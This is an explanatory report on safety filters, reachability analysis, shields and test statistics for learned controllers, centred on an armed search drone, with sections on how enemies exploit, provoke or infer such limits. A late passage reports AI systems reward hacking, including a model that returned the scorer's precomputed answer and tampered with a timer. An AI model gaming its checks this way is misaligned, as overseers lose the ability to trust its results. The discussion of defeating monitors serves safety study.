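The filter has to keep the drone in states from which it can still avoid breaking the limit. These are only some of the states inside the box, because a drone can be inside it now and already be unable to avoid leaving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time.

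Suppose the drone's fallback is to bank at 45 degrees and fly in a circle. At 160 km/h the circle has a radius of about 200 metres, so a drone flying straight at the edge must start turning at least that far from it. If the filter runs once a second, each cycle goes as follows.

1. The controller proposes a command, such as "fly straight on".
2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be a second later and whether the circle would still fit inside the box.
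3. If it would, the command passes unchanged. If not, the filter alters the command or replaces it with the turn.

When the drone is 250 metres from the edge, another second of straight flight would bring it to about 206 metres, so the filter allows the command. Another second after that would bring it to 161 metres, so the filter starts the turn and the drone stays just inside the edge.

The drone starts with a working fallback, and the filter blocks any command that would leave it without one. The limit therefore holds as long as the drone can keep circling, whatever the controller proposes. An engineer can prove this without knowing which of the 3,628,800 lane orders the software has drawn, and doesn't have to repeat the proof when someone retrains the controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself, even with the filter.

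### Backup controllers, reachability and shields

The drone in this example switches to a backup controller, which is the simplest design, but the timing is easy to get wrong. One common method simulates the untrusted controller a short way ahead and switches if it is about to break a limit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method can switch too late because of inertia and delays. If the monitor looked only one second ahead, it would switch about 44 metres from the edge, but this drone needs 200 metres to turn.

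Switching while the fallback still works is safe, but Miller and colleagues show that it can rule out safe uses of the main controller. For example, if the only fallback is a left turn, the filter will intervene when the drone has room to turn right but not left. Adding fallbacks reduces this problem. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has one fallback manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine.

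Reachability analysis doesn't assume any particular fallback. For every state x, it calculates

V(x) = the largest, over all possible commands, of the smallest future margin

where the margin is the drone's distance from the edge, counted as negative outside the box. If V(x) is at least zero, some series of commands will keep the drone inside. If it is below zero, none will. The result is the largest possible safe set, so the filter can leave the controller alone for as long as possible.

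The difficulty is the amount of computation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem numerically for a simple car with five state variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable would have 10 billion points. An aircraft model with eight variables would need a million times as many.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a logical component that prevents actions that violate formally defined safety constraints. Shields suit systems that choose from a set of separate actions, such as "launch" and "don't launch". In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield is a list of allowed actions for each state. If the policy chooses an action that isn't on the list, the system takes the best allowed action instead.

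A shield must also account for future states, since an action that is harmless now may lead to a state with no safe actions left. Miller and colleagues note that building a shield involves solving a game with several players, which requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computing. The adaptive version instead estimates its model from data as the system runs, and its designers report a trade-off between safety and the exploration needed to collect that data.

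### A speed limit that tightens near the boundary

Control barrier functions limit how fast the safety margin may shrink. If h is the margin, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a rate that the designer chooses. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use 0.1 per second. If h is the distance to a boundary, the closing speed may then not exceed 0.1 times that distance. An aircraft may close at 200 m/s from 2,000 metres but only 50 m/s from 500 metres. If it started at 2,000 metres and always closed as fast as the rule allowed, it would be 736 metres away after 10 seconds and 100 metres away after 30, and it would never arrive.

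Closing speed is only the part of the aircraft's speed directed at the boundary. At 500 metres, the aircraft can still fly at 200 m/s if its path is within about 14 degrees of parallel to the boundary. The filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the controller wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

When the system is far from the boundary, the desired command usually satisfies the rule, and the filter passes it unchanged. As the system gets closer, the filter makes small corrections that grow smoothly, whereas a switch to a backup controller can be abrupt.

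The rule guarantees safety only if the aircraft can always obey it. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary at 200 m/s from 2,000 metres is just within the limit. But a level turn at a 60-degree bank would have a radius of about 2,350 metres and take it across the boundary. The designer has to find a function that accounts for how tightly the aircraft can turn, which is the hard part of the method.

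Molnar and colleagues found a more obvious failure in one of their own simulations. Their first barrier function didn't account for the aircraft's roll angle, so the filter couldn't make the aircraft turn. Instead, it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in front of the geofence, a virtual boundary the aircraft must not cross. A second version included turning and kept the simulated aircraft clear of both a geofence and another aircraft. This version still didn't formally include limits on the controls, so the researchers tuned it until the commands looked reasonable.

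Wang, Cohen and colleagues compared several filters in 100 simulated runs of their simple car on a racetrack. The car avoided collisions in every run with the exact safe set from reachability analysis, and in 68, 73 and 86 per cent of runs with three classical kinds of barrier function. Those three filters didn't meet all the conditions of the mathematical guarantee, so their failures don't contradict it. Two of them, for example, didn't enforce the limits on the car's controls. A filter described as a "barrier function" therefore guarantees very little unless it meets those conditions.

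Filters that used neural networks to approximate the safe set did better, averaging 99 per cent or more. But training a network doesn't prove that it is safe, so engineers have to verify it separately. In a harder racing problem, Wang, Cohen and colleagues simulated each learned filter from a million starting states and concluded, with very high confidence, that at most 1 per cent of the states it certified as safe were unsafe. That error rate might be acceptable for a model car, but probably not for an armed drone next to a town.

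### Flight tests on a modified F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a barrier-based filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force uses to try out new flight-control software. The aircraft flew five times between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence, and g-forces between 0.2 and 4 g.

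The filter repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback, a level 180-degree turn. It then blended the pilot's command with the fallback:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

Well inside the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. If the pilot commands 3 g, the fallback commands 1 g, and λ is 0.5, the aircraft receives a 2 g command. For the g-force limits, the filter cut off any command outside the range.

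A human pilot, not a learned policy, gave the inputs in these tests. The pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, for example by trying to roll towards the geofence while flying alongside it. The aircraft stayed within its height limits and on the right side of the geofence. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real control system was more complicated than the filter's model of it.

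The proof does not depend on where the commands come from, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a tougher test than one trying to fly well. But a learned policy might give commands that no pilot would think of, or change them faster than a pilot could. Fourteen test points are also few. A filter that failed 5 per cent of such tests would pass 14 in a row about half the time, if the tests were independent.

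Molnar and colleagues had already tried a filter on a learned controller, but only in simulation. A neural network flew a detailed model of the VISTA, having been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to hold a given height, heading and speed. When the simulated aircraft flew towards another aircraft, the filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. The study covered only this scenario, and the controller's task was much simpler than those of the learned agents that fly simulated and real air combat. Together, the two studies provide evidence that a filter can work on a real jet and with a neural network in simulation, but neither tested a filter on a neural network flying a real jet.

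A controller that keeps learning in flight may treat the filter's corrections as errors to overcome. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a drone whose filter prioritizes staying within permitted roll and pitch angles over following commands accurately. Without an adjustment that made the learning component ignore the filter's interventions, it pushed harder and harder until it reached its own built-in limit, which could make the drone less stable.

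### Which limits a filter can enforce

A filter can enforce a limit if the system can measure the relevant quantity, predict how each command will affect it, and always find a command that keeps it within the limit. Only some of the limits in the search drone's orders meet these conditions.

| Limit | What the filter can check | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position, speed and heading | Turn the drone back |
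| Speed | Airspeed | Reduce power |
| Time | Clock and distance to the edge | Send the drone out of the box |
| Number of attacks | Count of launches | Block a second launch |
| Target type | Label from the recognition software | Block a launch without the right label |
| Proportionate harm | No direct measurement | Enforce a rough substitute, such as a minimum distance from schools |

The limit on the number of attacks is the easiest to enforce, because the filter can always block a launch. A time limit requires some planning. If the drone must be out of the box by minute 60 and needs nearly two minutes to get out from the centre, the filter must send it towards an edge by minute 58. The area limit must permit that exit, or the two limits will conflict. Molnar and colleagues note that a filter can combine several limits only if they don't require incompatible commands, and that the general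 conditions for this are still an open problem.

If the drone is armed, the filter that enforces the area limit has to check the aim point as well as the drone's position, because a missile launched inside the area can land outside it.

For target type, the filter can guarantee only that the recognition software labelled the object as a permitted target, not that the label is correct. If the software labels a civilian vehicle as a radar, the filter passes it. In the town that the real radar has left, the chance of a wrong attack is still 86 per cent.

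A second check can make wrong attacks much less likely. Suppose the filter also requires confirmation from a different kind of sensor, which wrongly confirms one in a hundred of these mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong attack falls to about 2 per cent. A wrong attack is still possible, though, whereas the drone cannot exceed a cap on launches.

Proportionality is even harder to enforce. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. No sensor can measure that advantage, because it depends on the rest of the campaign. Destroying a radar may matter a great deal an hour before an air raid and hardly at all the day after. A filter could block every launch against a target within 300 metres of a listed school, which would protect a school with a radar in its courtyard if someone had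 listed it. But someone still has to judge whether the attack as a whole is justified.

### Wrong models and false readings

The filter's predictions are only as accurate as its model. Suppose its model of the search drone leaves out wind, and a 15 m/s wind is blowing towards the edge. The drone drifts while it turns, so the turn takes about 320 metres instead of 200. A filter that waits until the drone is 206 metres from the edge will let it cross by more than 100 metres, even though its calculations are correct for still air. The model used in the VISTA tests also left out wind.

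Engineers can design for the worst case within a stated range, such as any wind up to 20 m/s, but the guarantee then covers only that range. *TrajEdit* (Teshome, Honarpisheh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated robot that uses a learned planner and is chased by a pursuer. Its barrier filter takes over when the pursuer gets close and is designed for the worst case, in which the pursuer approaches at top speed. The proof requires that the robot knows this speed and observes the pursuer's position exactly. If no command satisfies all the limits, the simulation ends, which isn't an option for a drone in the air.

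False readings are harder to handle because they can make a broken limit look intact. If the drone's satellite navigation is wrong by 500 metres, the filter will keep the drone inside a box 500 metres from the real one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studied the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a filter would supervise a learned autopilot. The hazards it lists include loss of satellite navigation, loss of sensors and a malicious actor taking control of the aircraft. The test plan assumed there was no adversary and kept a human safety pilot on board. A drone in combat would face an enemy and have no pilot on board, and the enemy might learn to use the filter's reactions against it.

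Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe checks that can catch bad data by testing for missing signals from components and for readings outside a reasonable range. Auto GCAS needs such checks because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. If a subsystem it depends on has failed, Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery. This is sensible with a pilot on board to take over, but a drone needs some other safe response, such as holding its fire and flying home on instruments that don't depend on the failed sensor.

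### The cost of intervening too early

Wider margins protect against errors in the model, but they also make the filter interfere when nothing is wrong. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false recovery. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would seem reasonable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

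Singletary and colleagues faced a similar trade-off on the VISTA. Their filter began to act fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Taking control from the pilot more sharply near the limit could have reduced both effects, but the team chose to leave the pilot some authority there. Designers of uncrewed aircraft have less reason to make that choice.

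A more cautious filter doesn't always reduce performance. In the simple racing test, one of the learned filters wrongly classed many safe states as unsafe, with an error rate of 37 per cent. Yet its car got further round the track on average than the one with the exact safe set, and had no collisions. How much a filter interferes depends on where the controller steers as well as on the size of the safe set.

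The drawback is easy to see with the search drone, which has to fly close to the edge of its box. If the filter turns it back 500 metres before the end of every lane, and its sensor doesn't cover the ground beyond that point, a tenth of the box goes unsearched. The commander could allow the drone to fly 500 metres beyond the search area on every side, but that strip might include a village that the original limits were meant to exclude.

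## Can an enemy exploit the limits themselves?

The search drone's filter turns it back before the edge of its box, whatever route the software has planned. Both the commander and an enemy who knows the rule can rely on this. Searching the lanes in a random order doesn't hide the limits, because they are the same for every order. The enemy can use them to stay out of the drone's reach, to trigger a safety reaction on purpose, or to guess the drone's next move when few safe moves are left.

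### Staying out of reach

A radar crew that knows the boundaries of the area where the drone may attack can move its radar outside them. If it knows the drone has a one-hour time limit, it can switch the radar off for that hour. A limit of one attack makes decoys more useful, since a cheap imitation that draws the drone's only missile protects the real radar. If the drone never fires within 300 metres of a school, the enemy may park the radar beside one, although the law of war forbids using civilians as shields.

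How much this matters depends on the commander's goal. If the goal was to clear the way for other aircraft, a radar that is off for an hour can't guide missiles at them during that time, so the commander gets much of the benefit without an attack. If the goal was to destroy the radar, the enemy has defeated the mission by waiting.

### Provoking the safety reaction

Some of the best evidence on how people treat a machine with a known safety reaction comes from driverless cars that always give way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings made by Waymo's driverless cars to compare 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 when one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers, and most of the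 difference remained at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1 per cent against 14.4 per cent). The data can't show whether drivers were taking advantage of the car or had correctly judged that it brakes reliably.

An online experiment gives clearer evidence of exploitation. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) paid people to cross a one-lane bridge 20 times, as quickly as possible, with a self-driving car coming the other way. In one group, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. All 16 people in this group who forced it back once did so again, and one described it as "completely submissive". In the other group, the car retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge for about 18 seconds, and only 17 of the 31 people who had forced it back did so again. The car also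 honked, which may explain part of the effect.

These people found the weakness within a few rounds, without seeing any software, and an enemy could probably do the same by watching drones. Retaliation is a weaker remedy against an enemy. It worked on the drivers because a delay cost them money, whereas a radar crew may be glad to delay the drone.

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem mathematically in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*. In their model, human drivers gradually switch to whatever behavior benefits them more, and the researchers proved that if the autonomous car always gives way, eventually no human driver does. In one simulation of a narrow road, there were 7.8 crashes per 10,000 encounters when both sides gave way, but 10.9 when only the car did.

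The car can prevent this by giving way less often. If it gives way with probability q, the payoffs in that simulation are

driver gives way: 65.5q + 17.9(1 − q)

driver doesn't: 96.8q − 69.2(1 − q)

These are equal when q is about 0.74. If the car gives way slightly less often, drivers do better by giving way themselves, and the crash rate is about 8.6 per 10,000. Always giving way was still the safest policy in two of the four kinds of road encounter that Zhang and colleagues studied.

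This would be a bad policy for an armed drone. In the model, a car that doesn't give way ignores its safety distance, and a drone that ignored its limits a quarter of the time would make the commander's forecast unreliable. The threat of a crash also works only because drivers would lose from one, whereas an enemy would welcome the drone's crash. A designer can therefore randomise how the drone keeps to its limits, as long as it always keeps to them.

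An enemy can benefit from provoking a drone without making it break a limit. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) tested five versions of a computer network under attack and proved that in each one the defender could always avoid the forbidden outcomes. But against an attacker that learned from experience, the defender kept an average of 22.7 per cent of the computers clean in one version and 80.7 per cent in another, although the two versions had nearly identical structural scores. A proof that a system can stay within its limits therefore doesn't show how well it will do its job under attack.

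The same could happen to drones that fly home whenever they lose satellite navigation. An enemy with a jammer could send them all home. The commander's prediction that no drone would leave the box would still be correct, but the prediction that one would finish the search within the hour would be wrong.

Safety filters can also fail outright. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) tested seven safety filters for humanoid robots and found that an attacker could bring about states where each one could no longer prevent a collision. A filter that always keeps a working fallback should avoid such states, but only if its model includes what the enemy can do.

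### Fewer moves near the edge

In the middle of the box, the drone can fly straight on or turn either way. When it is flying straight at the edge and is 206 metres away, it has to turn. If its only fallback is a left-hand circle, a gunner whose shell takes ten seconds to arrive can work out where to aim, because in that time the drone will fly 444 metres and turn through about 127 degrees.

Designers can already measure this loss of freedom. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields, including some for simulated drones, by the share of actions they still allow at a given level of safety. Hsain and Almuhammadi use a similar measure, "shield latitude".

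A safety reaction can also reveal secret information. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) considers an intruder who can see a controller's decisions and some of the system's behaviour. In its worked example, the decisions let the intruder identify the system's exact state. Similarly, an enemy who sees a drone turn sharply over empty ground can infer that there is probably a limit nearby.

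Some researchers design controllers for secrecy as well as safety. *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis for Control Systems* (2023) includes an example of a car that must stay safe while preventing an observer who tracks its position from ever being certain that it is on a confidential task. The paper assumes that the observer knows the system but not the controller, whereas an enemy who captures a drone may learn both. Hiding signals can also take a lot of resources, so *Synthesis with Privacy Against an Observer* (2024) specifies the amount needed to hide each signal and limits the total the designer can use.

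Secrecy is also harder to guarantee over a long mission. Wang and colleagues, whose agent hides its goal while staying inside an envelope, treat secrecy as a limit that holds at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. The guaranteed probability of keeping the secret for all H steps is then (1 − δ)^H. To be 99 per cent sure of keeping it for 100 steps, the agent needs a probability of about 99.99 per cent at each step.

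### Keeping the limits secret

An enemy that doesn't know the limits can leave a margin for error, and may lose little by doing so. Stagg, Peterson and Weintraub (2025), in *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer*, simulated an aircraft flying round a weapon whose position, heading, speed, range and turning circle were known only roughly. Cutting the accepted risk of coming within the weapon's reach from 50 per cent to 1 per cent lengthened the trip by only about 3 per cent. However, the simulation involved a single weapon in open space, and an enemy with only one usable road would find it harder to leave a margin.

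Limits also become harder to keep secret as the enemy watches the system operate. A drone that searches its whole box reveals where the box is in a single flight. An observer can use software to infer less obvious limits, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews many methods for doing so. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes a method that learns limits from safe behaviour alone, without seeing any broken, and includes a quadcopter among its examples.

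These inferences systematically overestimate the forbidden zone. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the inferred zone also includes every state from which the system could no longer avoid a violation. An enemy who watched the search drone fly straight at the edge and turn would place the edge about 200 metres too far inside the box. A radar crew might then park within the drone's reach by mistake, but a cautious crew would move another few hundred metres farther out. The methods also require some idea of what the system is trying to achieve, which an enemy may not have.

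### Varying or widening the limits

Changing the limits between missions makes old observations less useful. If the commander shifts the 10 km box by up to 2 km in any direction each time, the radar crew has to leave an area of 14 km by 14 km to be sure of being outside the box. That area is 196 square kilometres instead of 100.

If the commander chooses the box before take-off, the forecast for that mission is as good as before. But someone has to keep track of schools and traffic over the whole 196 square kilometres. If the drone chose its own box after take-off, the commander would have to judge beforehand whether an attack anywhere in that area would be acceptable. Letting the drone choose would also conflict with paragraph 7C of the UN draft.

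The commander can vary the time limit as well. If the drone stays for 60, 90 or 120 minutes with equal probability, a crew that switches its radar on after 61 minutes will find the drone still there two times in three. To be safe, the crew has to keep the radar off for two hours, which may suit the commander well. But the commander's forecast may then have to hold for two hours, and more civilians could enter the box in that time.

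Making the box larger than the task needs gives the drone more moves near the old edge but also exposes more people to mistakes. Adding 1 km on every side of the town's box increases its area to 144 square kilometres. If the extra land has as much traffic as the rest, the drone could come across 2,880 civilian vehicles instead of 2,000. The chance of a wrong attack if the radar has left then rises from 86 to 94 per cent.

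It would be better to widen only the area where the drone may fly and keep the original limit on where it may attack. The chance of a wrong attack then stays at 86 per cent, although the drone could crash on people who were outside the original flight area. This change makes the drone's moves harder to guess, but the enemy can still shelter outside the attack area.

### Choosing among several safe reactions

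The drone is harder to hit if it chooses at random between turning left and turning right at the edge. After ten seconds it will be at one of two points about 640 metres apart, so a gunner with one shot has at best an even chance of aiming at the correct one. The commander can still be sure the drone will stay in the box, because both turning circles fit inside it.

This needs more room in some places. A drone flying straight at the edge needs 200 metres to turn either way, but one flying parallel to the edge needs 400 metres to turn towards it and none to turn away. The search drone could keep both options for most of its flight, since the centre of its outermost lane is 500 metres from the edge, but it may have only one in a corner. Testers also have to check every extra reaction, including what happens if the drone starts one too late.

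Randomising the drone's reactions does little against provocation if every safe reaction ends the mission. An enemy who jams its navigation to stop the mission succeeds whichever way it flies home. Designers would do better to add a reaction that lets the drone continue safely, such as navigating by landmarks.

### Unpredictability at the level of armies

The United States has considered unpredictability for whole armies. Its 2018 defence strategy suggested that less predictable operations might deter China and Russia, and the US Army asked RAND to examine the idea. Priebe, O'Mahony and colleagues, in *Operational unpredictability and deterrence*, assessed four approaches. A 2021 summary, RAND's *Can the U.S. Military Strengthen Deterrence by Becoming More Operationally Unpredictable?*, gives these ratings of how likely each was to improve deterrence:

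| Approach | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy forces at irregular times and places | Low | Low |
| Demonstrate capabilities that allow new ways of fighting | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bluff about such capabilities | Moderate | Low |
| Regularly reveal secret capabilities | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements based on limited public information, not measured effects. Irregular deployments scored badly because Russia and China could probably see large movements coming, and small ones would make little difference. The researchers also warned that unpredictability could be expensive, reduce readiness and make rivals feel more threatened. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), a later RAND report concluded that short-notice deployments to Europe carried a higher risk of escalation with Russia than forces based there. Long deployments to the Middle East had also left few ships and squadrons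 free for surprise moves, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

The low rating for irregular deployments has little bearing on drones, because software can change a drone's route at almost no cost and without warning. The finding about new capabilities is more relevant. RAND argued that a force can create uncertainty openly, by showing the enemy that it has several good options without revealing which it will use. Similarly, a radar crew that knows every box a drone might search must still prepare for each one.

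Disclosing a limit may also reduce the risk of escalation. If drones patrol near a border but never cross it, telling the neighbouring country so could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

### Who needs to know the limits?

As with the policy, testers, lawyers and allied pilots need to know the limits, but every person who knows them is another possible leak.

A force can avoid much of this conflict by sharing the range of possible limits widely and the values for a particular mission with very few people. For example, testers and the lawyers who review the weapon need to know that the drone may search any 10 km box within a larger region, for up to two hours, with at most one attack, but not which box it will search on a given mission. The commander's legal adviser and any allied pilot who has to fly nearby do need to know the box, but they have to keep it secret for only a few hours.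 Investigators can have the exact values afterwards, provided that the commander draws new ones independently for each mission.

Some limits, such as a ban on firing near schools, have to stay the same. Much of the law behind them is public, and an enemy can learn the rest by watching the drone. The commander should assume that the enemy knows these limits and plan for it to put a radar in a school courtyard. The drone can report the radar and leave the decision to a person, who may wait until it moves or find another way to protect aircraft.

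## Can operators foresee the effects of a learned policy?

When software picks a search drone's lanes at random, nobody knows the order in advance, but an engineer can read the odds in the code. If the drone's policy comes from training, there may be no such code. Operators then have to predict its behavior mainly from tests, and a policy can pass tests because of conditions that don't hold in war.

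### Where the rules come from

A learned policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that turns sensor readings into commands. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward, which scores each simulated run. For the search drone, they might give 100 points each time it detects a radar, and take away 1 point for every minute in the air and 1,000 for leaving the box. The weights start out random, so the drone flies aimlessly at first. After each batch of runs, software adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely, and it may repeat this millions of times.

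Training therefore searches for weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = average of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) over the training conditions

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps in a run. The designers choose the rewards and the conditions. They don't choose how the drone turns at the end of a lane, or which features of an image mark a radar. Anyone who opens the finished policy to look for its rules finds only the weights.

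Even for simple tasks, designers can't easily foresee what training will produce. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, trained networks to fly a simulated F-16 down a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long. The reward at first penalised distance from the centre, and later gave points for passing markers. Search expected a network with memory to do better than one without, but found no significant difference, and neither reached the end reliably. Both did worse when they received the aircraft's speed, roll and position as well as the distances to the walls, although a human pilot would want that information.

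Some designs are easier to inspect. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that switches among several policies, each specialised for one part of a dogfight. An engineer can record which policy is in control, though each policy is still learned.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but their operators can't confidently say where those conditions end. He calls it a misunderstanding to describe such systems as simply "unpredictable".

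### Unfamiliar scenes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Patrick Tucker described a military example in Defense One in 2021. The US Air Force had trained an experimental target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When the program was given images of several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, according to the general who recounted the test, but its confidence scores implied 90 per cent accuracy. An operator relying on those scores would have had no warning of the errors.

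Scharre also cites networks that generally recognised objects well but labelled images of static and wavy lines as animals with over 99.6 per cent confidence. The ICRC warned about this kind of mistake, which a person would never make.

More varied training data helps, but a weapon may still perform poorly in conditions that the data covered. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical terrain. The example is not experimental evidence, but it suggests that commanders should ask where a weapon has been tested as well as what its training data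 contained.

### A reward followed to the letter

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and they expected that a high score would mean a fast race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race.

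The search drone's reward has the same flaw. It gives 100 points per detection, so the drone could score more by circling one radar and detecting it repeatedly than by searching the rest of the box. A safety filter would keep the drone inside the box but wouldn't make it search. The designers would probably notice this quickly and award points for each radar only once, so flaws that nobody noticed in simulation are a greater concern for a commander.

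Newer and far more capable systems still do this. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that an OpenAI model asked to write a faster program instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It also interfered with the timer. Nobody could tell from its excellent score whether the model could do the task.

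### A goal that matched only in training

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a simple video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles as well as before, but it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

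Suppose that every radar in the search drone's training runs stood next to a road junction. A policy that looks for radars and a policy that looks for large vehicles at junctions might then get the same score on every run, and more tests with radars at junctions could not tell them apart. The designers can tell the policies apart by moving the radars, as Langosco and colleagues could by moving the coin, but only if the designers suspect that junctions matter.

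### What 300 clean trials prove

Since operators can't read the rules of a learned policy, much of their confidence in it has to come from counting failures. Here a trial is one complete mission, and a violation is any break of the drone's limits, such as an attack on something other than a radar. If the true violation rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A drone with a higher violation rate would be even less likely to pass, so testers who see no violations in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

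As an approximation, n trials without a violation rule out violation rates above 3/n. One violation in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Demonstrating that an event is rare takes an enormous number of trials. Search cites US Air Force Test Center guidance that treats a likelihood of one in 10 as high, one in 10,000 as medium and one in 10 million as negligible.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
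|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

At ten missions a day, 30,000 trials would take about eight years. A simulator could run 30 million, but the result would depend on how well the simulator matches reality. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly agents after training them in simulation, to check for differences between simulation and the real world. The trials would also have to start again after retraining, because the old ones tested a different policy.

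### Conditions chosen by an enemy

The calculation holds only if missions in use resemble missions in testing. Suppose the drone commits a violation on 0.1 per cent of missions in clear air and 30 per cent in thick smoke, and one mission in a hundred has smoke. Its overall violation rate is about 0.4 per cent. If testers fly 300 ordinary missions, they have about a 30 per cent chance of seeing no violations, in which case they would correctly report that the rate is below 1 per cent. But if the enemy lights smoky fires around its radars before every attack, the rate rises to 30 per cent.

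Enemy crews don't need to understand the policy to make it fail. They can try smoke, nets and decoys and keep using whatever works, or train an opponent in simulation to defeat the policy.

Testers can respond by running 300 trials for each combination of conditions. Ten kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and six kinds of disguise make 300 combinations, which would require 90,000 trials. If there were no failures, the result would hold for any mixture of those combinations, including one chosen by the enemy. With so many separate tests, though, the testers would need more than 95 per cent confidence in each. The result still wouldn't cover a disguise the testers hadn't thought of.

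### A hundred copies

Scharre's early report explains why a fault in an autonomous weapon could be worse than a soldier's mistake. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time, but identical weapons probably share any software flaw. He therefore argues that armed forces should consider the damage all weapons of one type could do together if they started to fail.

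Suppose a commander launches 100 copies of the search drone, each with a 1 per cent chance of a violation. If the violations are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If a single shared flaw causes every violation, either all 100 drones commit one or none do.

| | Independent errors | One fully shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of violations | 1 | 1 |
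| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same in both columns, but the risks are very different. Independent errors are likely to cause a small amount of harm, but a disaster is almost impossible. With a shared flaw, there will probably be no wrong attacks at all, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100. A limit of one attack per drone doesn't prevent those 100 attacks, so the commander also needs a limit for the whole group.

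Testing one drone 300 times can't distinguish between the two columns, because a single drone fails equally often in both. Testers would have to fly several copies together and see whether they fail on the same missions.

Software caused a shared failure in crewed aircraft long before learned policies were common. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Sending any one of them across alone would have revealed the fault.

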